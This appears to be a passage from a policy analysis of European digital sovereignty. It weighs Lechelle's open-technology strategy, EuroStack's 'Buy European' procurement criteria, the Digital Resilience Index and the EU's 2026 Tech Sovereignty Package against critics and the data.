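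The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The episode strongly supports Lechelle's warning about dependence. Six months earlier, he and his co-presenters had listed a "killswitch" among the risks to European companies, and the US government then used one against its allies without notice. The damage was limited because the cutoff lasted less than three weeks and left older models running. But a European company that had built a product on Fable 5 could only wait or switch to a weaker model.

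Lechelle told parliament that Europe doesn't have a supply problem. That may be true of rented servers, which Scaleway and OVH both sell, but no European company offered an equivalent of Fable 5. Szczepanski (2026) argued in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks technological results.

### Ten years behind, or one?

Lucas is fairly optimistic. In June he said that Europe was ten years late in cloud computing but is only about a year behind in AI. Arthur Mensch of Mistral sounded more urgent in May, when he told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe has two years to act before it becomes a mere customer of American and Chinese suppliers. The two estimates are compatible, because Lucas was describing how far behind Europe is and Mensch was describing how long it has before the market settles.

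Mensch and Lechelle disagree about where to start. Lechelle says Amazon's cloud business makes 80% of its revenue from virtual machines, which are rented shares of a server. He calls these a commodity that French companies often sell for less, so buyers could switch now. Mensch thinks such products earn too little to build an industry on. He wants Europe to win the profitable AI business first and use the income to expand into basic cloud services. Mensch's plan would suit Mistral, and Lechelle's would suit his former company.

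D'Agrain objects to any plan that neglects the cloud, and he criticised Draghi for suggesting that Europe had already lost in cloud computing and should concentrate on AI. He points out that AI runs on cloud infrastructure, and he estimates that infrastructure makes up 80% of AI's full cost. This supports Lechelle's view that Europe needs its own data centres. But Mensch has the stronger argument about how to pay for them, because selling cheap virtual machines is unlikely to fund frontier training.

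In late 2026, European models still trail those of the leading American labs. In June the French AI and Digital Council said that Europe relies too heavily on American or Chinese models and must build its own capacity for frontier research, beyond what start-ups and public research now offer. Lucas didn't say which models he was comparing when he put Europe a year behind, so his estimate is hard to check.

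## What does he want Europe to do?

Lechelle wants Europe to build on open technology and to spend more of its money with European suppliers. Open technology would let small companies compete without building everything themselves, and the spending would give them the customers he thinks they lack. The argument for openness is his own, but he shares most of the spending proposals with Hub France IA or EuroStack.

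### Openness as a way to catch up

Lechelle calls openness "the weapon of challengers" and his strategy "ouvertarisme", from *ouvert*, French for "open". The publisher of his book *Ouvertarisme* (2025) describes the strategy as an industrial and political one of deliberate openness in standards, software, data, hardware and governance.

In his March 2026 testimony to the Assemblée nationale, he said challengers everywhere use openness to catch up. He cited China, which he said has had open source in its national strategy since 2022, and Lithuania, which used it to digitise its economy.

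Suppose a start-up wants to sell software to hospitals. It can take the operating system Linux and the database PostgreSQL for free, and spend its money on the part that hospitals will pay for. If its cloud provider raises prices, it can move to another provider that runs the same database. If it had used a database that only Amazon offers, it would first have to rewrite part of its product. Souveraine Tech's *Open source et propriétaire* points out that no French software company could afford to rewrite an operating system's core, so sharing the cost worldwide is the only realistic option.

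Lechelle concedes that the cloud is harder to open up than telephony, where customers can change operator and keep their number. A cloud customer depends on many layers of software, so Lechelle would require compatibility one layer at a time. He also told the committee that anything open is interoperable, which is too strong because two open programs can store data in incompatible formats, although openness lets anyone write a converter.

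He wants AI to be open to inspection. "AI should be a white box, not a black box," he said at a Paris conference, according to French Tech Journal, and he added that people should use it on their own devices. Many scikit-learn models meet both demands, but a large language model with open weights meets only the second well. A hospital can run it on its own servers and keep patient data in-house, but a doctor can't tell from billions of published numbers why the model gave a particular answer.

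### Who benefits from open code?

American companies can use open code as freely as European ones, because open-source licences don't restrict use by nationality. Americans download scikit-learn far more than the French do. Openness therefore helps a challenger most when software costs are holding it back, and much less when the larger rival's advantage is its data centres or existing customers.

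Large companies can also profit from open code without paying much towards it. Elastic, a company founded in Amsterdam, published a search engine that Amazon then sold as a cloud service. Elastic restricted its licence in 2021, and Amazon then developed its own version from the last code released under the open licence. Souveraine Tech concludes from such cases that a shared resource with no business model ends up controlled by someone who has one. Masutti (2024), in *Communs numériques et souveraineté*, argues that multinationals have pushed aside community-run alternatives and even exhausted their resources, while the state looked on indulgently.

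Probabl is Lechelle's own attempt to build a business around a shared resource. He also praised Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for critical open-source components wherever they come from. Such components need this support. In 2024, an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely installed compression tool that relied on volunteer maintenance.

He thinks DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, is right to use open source but should buy software from companies that maintain the code rather than develop its own. Chatelain, the rapporteur, replied that DINUM and the German agency do complementary jobs. The agency funds low-level components, while DINUM makes tools that civil servants use directly.

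Souveraine Tech's more basic objection is that a licence doesn't determine who controls a program. A closed program written by a French team under French law may leave France more independent than an open one whose main contributors work for American cloud companies. Most French open-source code, including scikit-learn, is also hosted on GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which has restricted accounts to comply with US sanctions.

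The reply is that users of open code can move it elsewhere. If GitHub blocked scikit-learn tomorrow, its maintainers could publish their copies on another site, whereas customers of a closed program would need its owner's permission. Souveraine Tech accepts this advantage, and Lechelle wants governance to be open too. They still disagree about public purchasing. Lechelle suggests requiring open-source foundations in tenders, while Souveraine Tech would judge suppliers on their ownership, staff, data and exit terms, whatever their licence.

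### The cost of frontier models

Lechelle does not appear to have explained publicly how an open approach would fund the training of a frontier model. Open weights mainly help the people who use a model. A European company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept access to it when Washington cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, though that model would probably have been weaker than Fable 5.

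The developer still has to pay for training, and giving away the weights makes it harder to earn the money back. Mistral, which made its name with open weights, has kept some of its models closed. A European company can instead use open weights from an American or Chinese lab, but then it depends on that lab to publish the next version.

The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) notes in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) that training a large language model takes high-performance computing, but a small one can run on an ordinary computer. Lechelle's strategy is therefore much better suited to spreading AI through the European economy than to catching up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

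### Finding customers for small firms

In its collective manifesto chapter, Hub France IA proposes a doctrine of "openness-as-policy", which would favour open science, data, standards, source code and model weights wherever possible. It also calls for "liberal protectionism", or policies that shelter small firms so they can emerge against larger rivals.

Its model is the US Small Business Act. Congress passed the Act in 1953, although Lechelle dated it to 1969 at the hearing. The federal government now aims to give small businesses at least 23% of the value of its main contracts and reserves some contracts for them. The EU has had a "Small Business Act for Europe" since 2008, which Lechelle called non-functional. It is a set of principles with no comparable purchasing target.

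The American Act favours small companies over large ones, including large American ones. A faithful European copy would help Probabl against SAP as well as Microsoft, unlike a rule that favours all European suppliers.

Lechelle argued that US agencies helped create the hyperscalers by placing orders instead of giving subsidies, and he said Google had benefited from large federal budgets. Google is a poor example, because federal research grants supported the Stanford work behind its search engine before the company existed, and a grant is closer to a subsidy than to an order.

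The Hub's other proposals concern infrastructure and money. It wants:

- cloud services under European control, with a single, simpler certification process;
- cheap low-carbon electricity to run them, so that Europe can close the gap with American and Chinese competitors;
- incentives to steer some of Europe's savings into AI for health, the environment, cybersecurity and robotics;
- tax incentives for private companies that buy French and European products.

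The Hub does not specify the incentives for savers. They matter a good deal, because the savers could lose money if the companies failed.

At the hearing, Lechelle proposed two changes to public tenders. He would split large contracts into layers, so that a small cloud company could bid to supply servers without also offering office software. He would also let buyers require an open-source foundation, which he presented as a way around the EU's insistence on the lowest bid. EU law already allows buyers to weigh quality as well as price, so this obstacle is smaller than he suggested.

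He said that redirecting 1 to 3% of the €260–300 billion that leaves Europe each year would double or triple local suppliers' revenue. This seems too optimistic. The market figures in the previous section imply that European cloud providers earned about €9 billion in Europe in 2024. One percent of €260 billion is €2.6 billion, which would raise their revenue by less than a third. Three percent of €300 billion is €9 billion, which would double their revenue, but only if all the money went to cloud providers and none to software companies.

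Public purchasing can't redirect all of this spending either. Caffarra estimated that private buyers account for 80% of demand. She hopes they will follow the government's example, perhaps by forming buyers' alliances so that no company has to switch alone.

### Buy European

EuroStack's campaign has three slogans. "Buy European" means directing purchases to European suppliers. "Sell European" means getting small suppliers to combine their products into packages that can compete with American ones. "Fund European" means investing in those suppliers.

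The first needs a definition of "European", since American companies also sell cloud services from European data centres. EuroStack's *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) proposes five criteria:

1. **Jurisdiction:** The ultimate parent company has its headquarters and legal home in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association (which includes Switzerland), and nobody outside the EU has decisive control.
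2. **Technology:** The service uses open standards and mostly open-source software.
3. **Operations:** The data centres, control systems and staff with privileged access are all in Europe.
4. **Data:** All customer data stays in the EU, and encryption makes it impossible for the provider to read it.
5. **Economy:** Most of the research and development behind the core technology takes place in Europe.

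The first criterion is pass or fail. For the rest, the public buyer sets minimum requirements and scores the bids.

Suppose a city wants to rent cloud servers. Amazon fails the first test, wherever its servers are, because its parent company is American. Bleu, the French-run cloud that uses Microsoft's technology, could pass the first test but would score badly on the second, which covers open source and research. Scaleway could do well on both. A European company selling closed software would pass the first but lose points on the second.

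The fourth criterion is difficult for AI providers to meet because a hosted language model normally has to read a user's text to answer it. Even Mistral could struggle to show that it can't see the data. Some chips can shield data during processing, but their main suppliers are American.

EuroStack asks for "a portion" of public demand to go to European suppliers but gives no percentage, so nobody can work out what the proposal would cost or how much business it would create.

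It calls for an EU regulation because a directive would take about two years to pass into national law and could produce 27 different versions. Lechelle told the committee that agreement among all 27 countries is unrealistic. He would start with a coalition of willing countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark. A regulation of this kind doesn't normally need unanimity, but it needs support from many more than four governments.

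Lechelle and seven other board members signed EuroStack's *Digitale Souveränität für Europa* (2026), so it is better evidence of his views than the purchasing proposal. In the February letter, they asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz and two German ministers to defend a European preference in digital technology during negotiations on the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act, and to treat digital technology separately from cars, chemicals and machinery, whose manufacturers fear retaliation in their export markets.

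Opponents say such a preference would break World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing. The signatories give three replies:

- **Other powers do it.** The US has had a Buy American Act since 1933. However, it waives the Act for many larger contracts when the supplier comes from a country in the WTO's purchasing agreement, and EU countries are covered.
- **The EU often ignores WTO rulings.** The letter puts its record of robust compliance at under 40% of the cases it lost. But it also accepts that a country which ignores a ruling may face countermeasures, which are exactly what German exporters fear.
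- **EU law allows exceptions for essential security interests.** This is a strong argument for emergency systems or health records. It would be much harder to make for the software that books a town's tennis courts.

Matthias Bauer of ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, opposes the campaign on economic grounds. In *EuroStack’s Hypocrisy*, he argues that strict purchasing rules would raise costs, narrow choice and provoke retaliation. He puts the gap between EU and US investment in cloud and related sectors at $1.36 trillion. He also cites an ECIPE estimate that broad restrictions could cost the EU €610 billion a year, or nearly 4% of its GDP.

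On cost, Lechelle says French servers are often cheaper. He said at the hearing that the aim is not to exclude American products, and Caffarra said nobody was proposing a break with the United States. Bauer's figures are indeed for a far larger change than Lechelle's shift of 1 to 3%. But cheaper servers don't resolve Bauer's worry about more specialised services, and EuroStack's first criterion would exclude American companies from every tender it covered.

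Bauer's charge of hypocrisy is weaker. He lists EuroStack supporters who use Microsoft, Amazon and Zoom, but people who complain about dependence are usually dependent themselves. Bauer wants public bodies to buy from several cloud companies, regardless of nationality. That would protect them if one company raised its prices, but not if all the suppliers were American and Washington ordered them to stop service.

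### Measuring dependence

Lechelle proposes the Digital Resilience Index for companies that don't know how dependent they are. He, Djaïz and Pons launched it at the French economy ministry on 26 January 2026, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *À l'heure de l'action en faveur d'une souveraineté numérique française et européenne* (2026). RTE, which runs France's electricity grid, and Docaposte, the post office's digital subsidiary, helped design it.

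A company first lists the systems it can't work without and what each one relies on. It then scores those systems itself against eight pillars: governance, legal exposure, control of data and AI, operational autonomy, supply chain, interoperability, security and environmental sustainability. Consultancies and auditors can apply for accreditation to carry out assessments and certify the results.

The December 2025 slides by Djaiz and colleagues include a dashboard for an imaginary company:

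| Application | Importance | Autonomy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance software | Critical | 48 | 59 |
| Customer records | High | 62 | 71 |
| Human resources and payroll | Medium | 76 | 73 |
| Customer portal | Critical | 43 | 52 |
| Business analytics | Medium | 82 | 80 |

The overall scores add up to 335, for a mean of 67, but the customer portal scored only 52. The two weakest applications, with a mean of 55.5, are also the only two the company considers critical. If critical applications counted double, the company's score would fall to about 64.

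The overall scores can hide problems too, because they combine autonomy with maturity, compliance and cybersecurity. The finance software scores only 48 for autonomy but 59 overall, partly because it gets 72 for compliance. A secure and compliant American service could therefore score reasonably well even if the US government could switch it off. A board would learn more from the autonomy score than from the overall score.

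The founders call the index an open standard, but its Creative Commons licence forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. Software with those restrictions would not count as open source. The second restriction makes sense, because companies couldn't compare scores if each changed the method. Djaïz's consultancy also sells a four-week assessment, so one of the founders earns money when companies use the index.

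There appears to be no public count of companies that have completed an assessment. The employers' federation Medef presented the index to its members in May 2026, along with a survey of more than 500 French business leaders. Medef's *Résilience et autonomie numériques* (2026) reports that 48% of them had taken concrete steps to improve their digital resilience and 38% had done nothing specific. The survey doesn't show how many used the index.

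It does challenge Lechelle's claim that Europe has no supply problem. The obstacle leaders named most often was a lack of mature, competitive European alternatives (29%), followed by the cost of switching (24%). Some leaders may not know what is available, which the index could help with, but others may have looked and found nothing good enough.

### What the EU has taken up

The EU had not made any of these purchasing rules law by early December 2026, but the European Commission had proposed something similar. Its Tech Sovereignty Package of 3 June contains two draft laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology and AI in energy.

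The cloud act comes closest to EuroStack's proposal. Governments would have to assess which public services need protection from foreign control, and the act would grade cloud services on four levels of sovereignty. Public bodies would have to keep sensitive data on services that EU entities control, according to Mondaq's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package with major implications for digital markets*. When comparing bids, they could also give credit for design, manufacturing or operational control in the EU.

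This is milder than EuroStack's single pass-or-fail test, because the strictness would depend on how sensitive the service is. In its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission also promises market access to companies from partner countries that meet the required level. The Commission wants to create openings for smaller EU providers and describes open source as a way to strengthen sovereignty, so it shares much of Lechelle's reasoning, whether or not he influenced it.

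The proposal also addresses the cost of computing, a problem that openness doesn't solve. It aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to support joint research on frontier AI.

Far more money would go to infrastructure than to open source. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large AI computing centres. Open source would get €2 billion over seven years, or about €290 million a year. Most of these figures are amounts the Commission hopes to mobilise, not money it has already set aside.

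The European Parliament and the national governments must both approve the cloud act. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty levels will be one of the main points of dispute. In mid-November EPRS still listed the act as legislation in progress. It reported that several European organisations supported the act, while other groups, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory.
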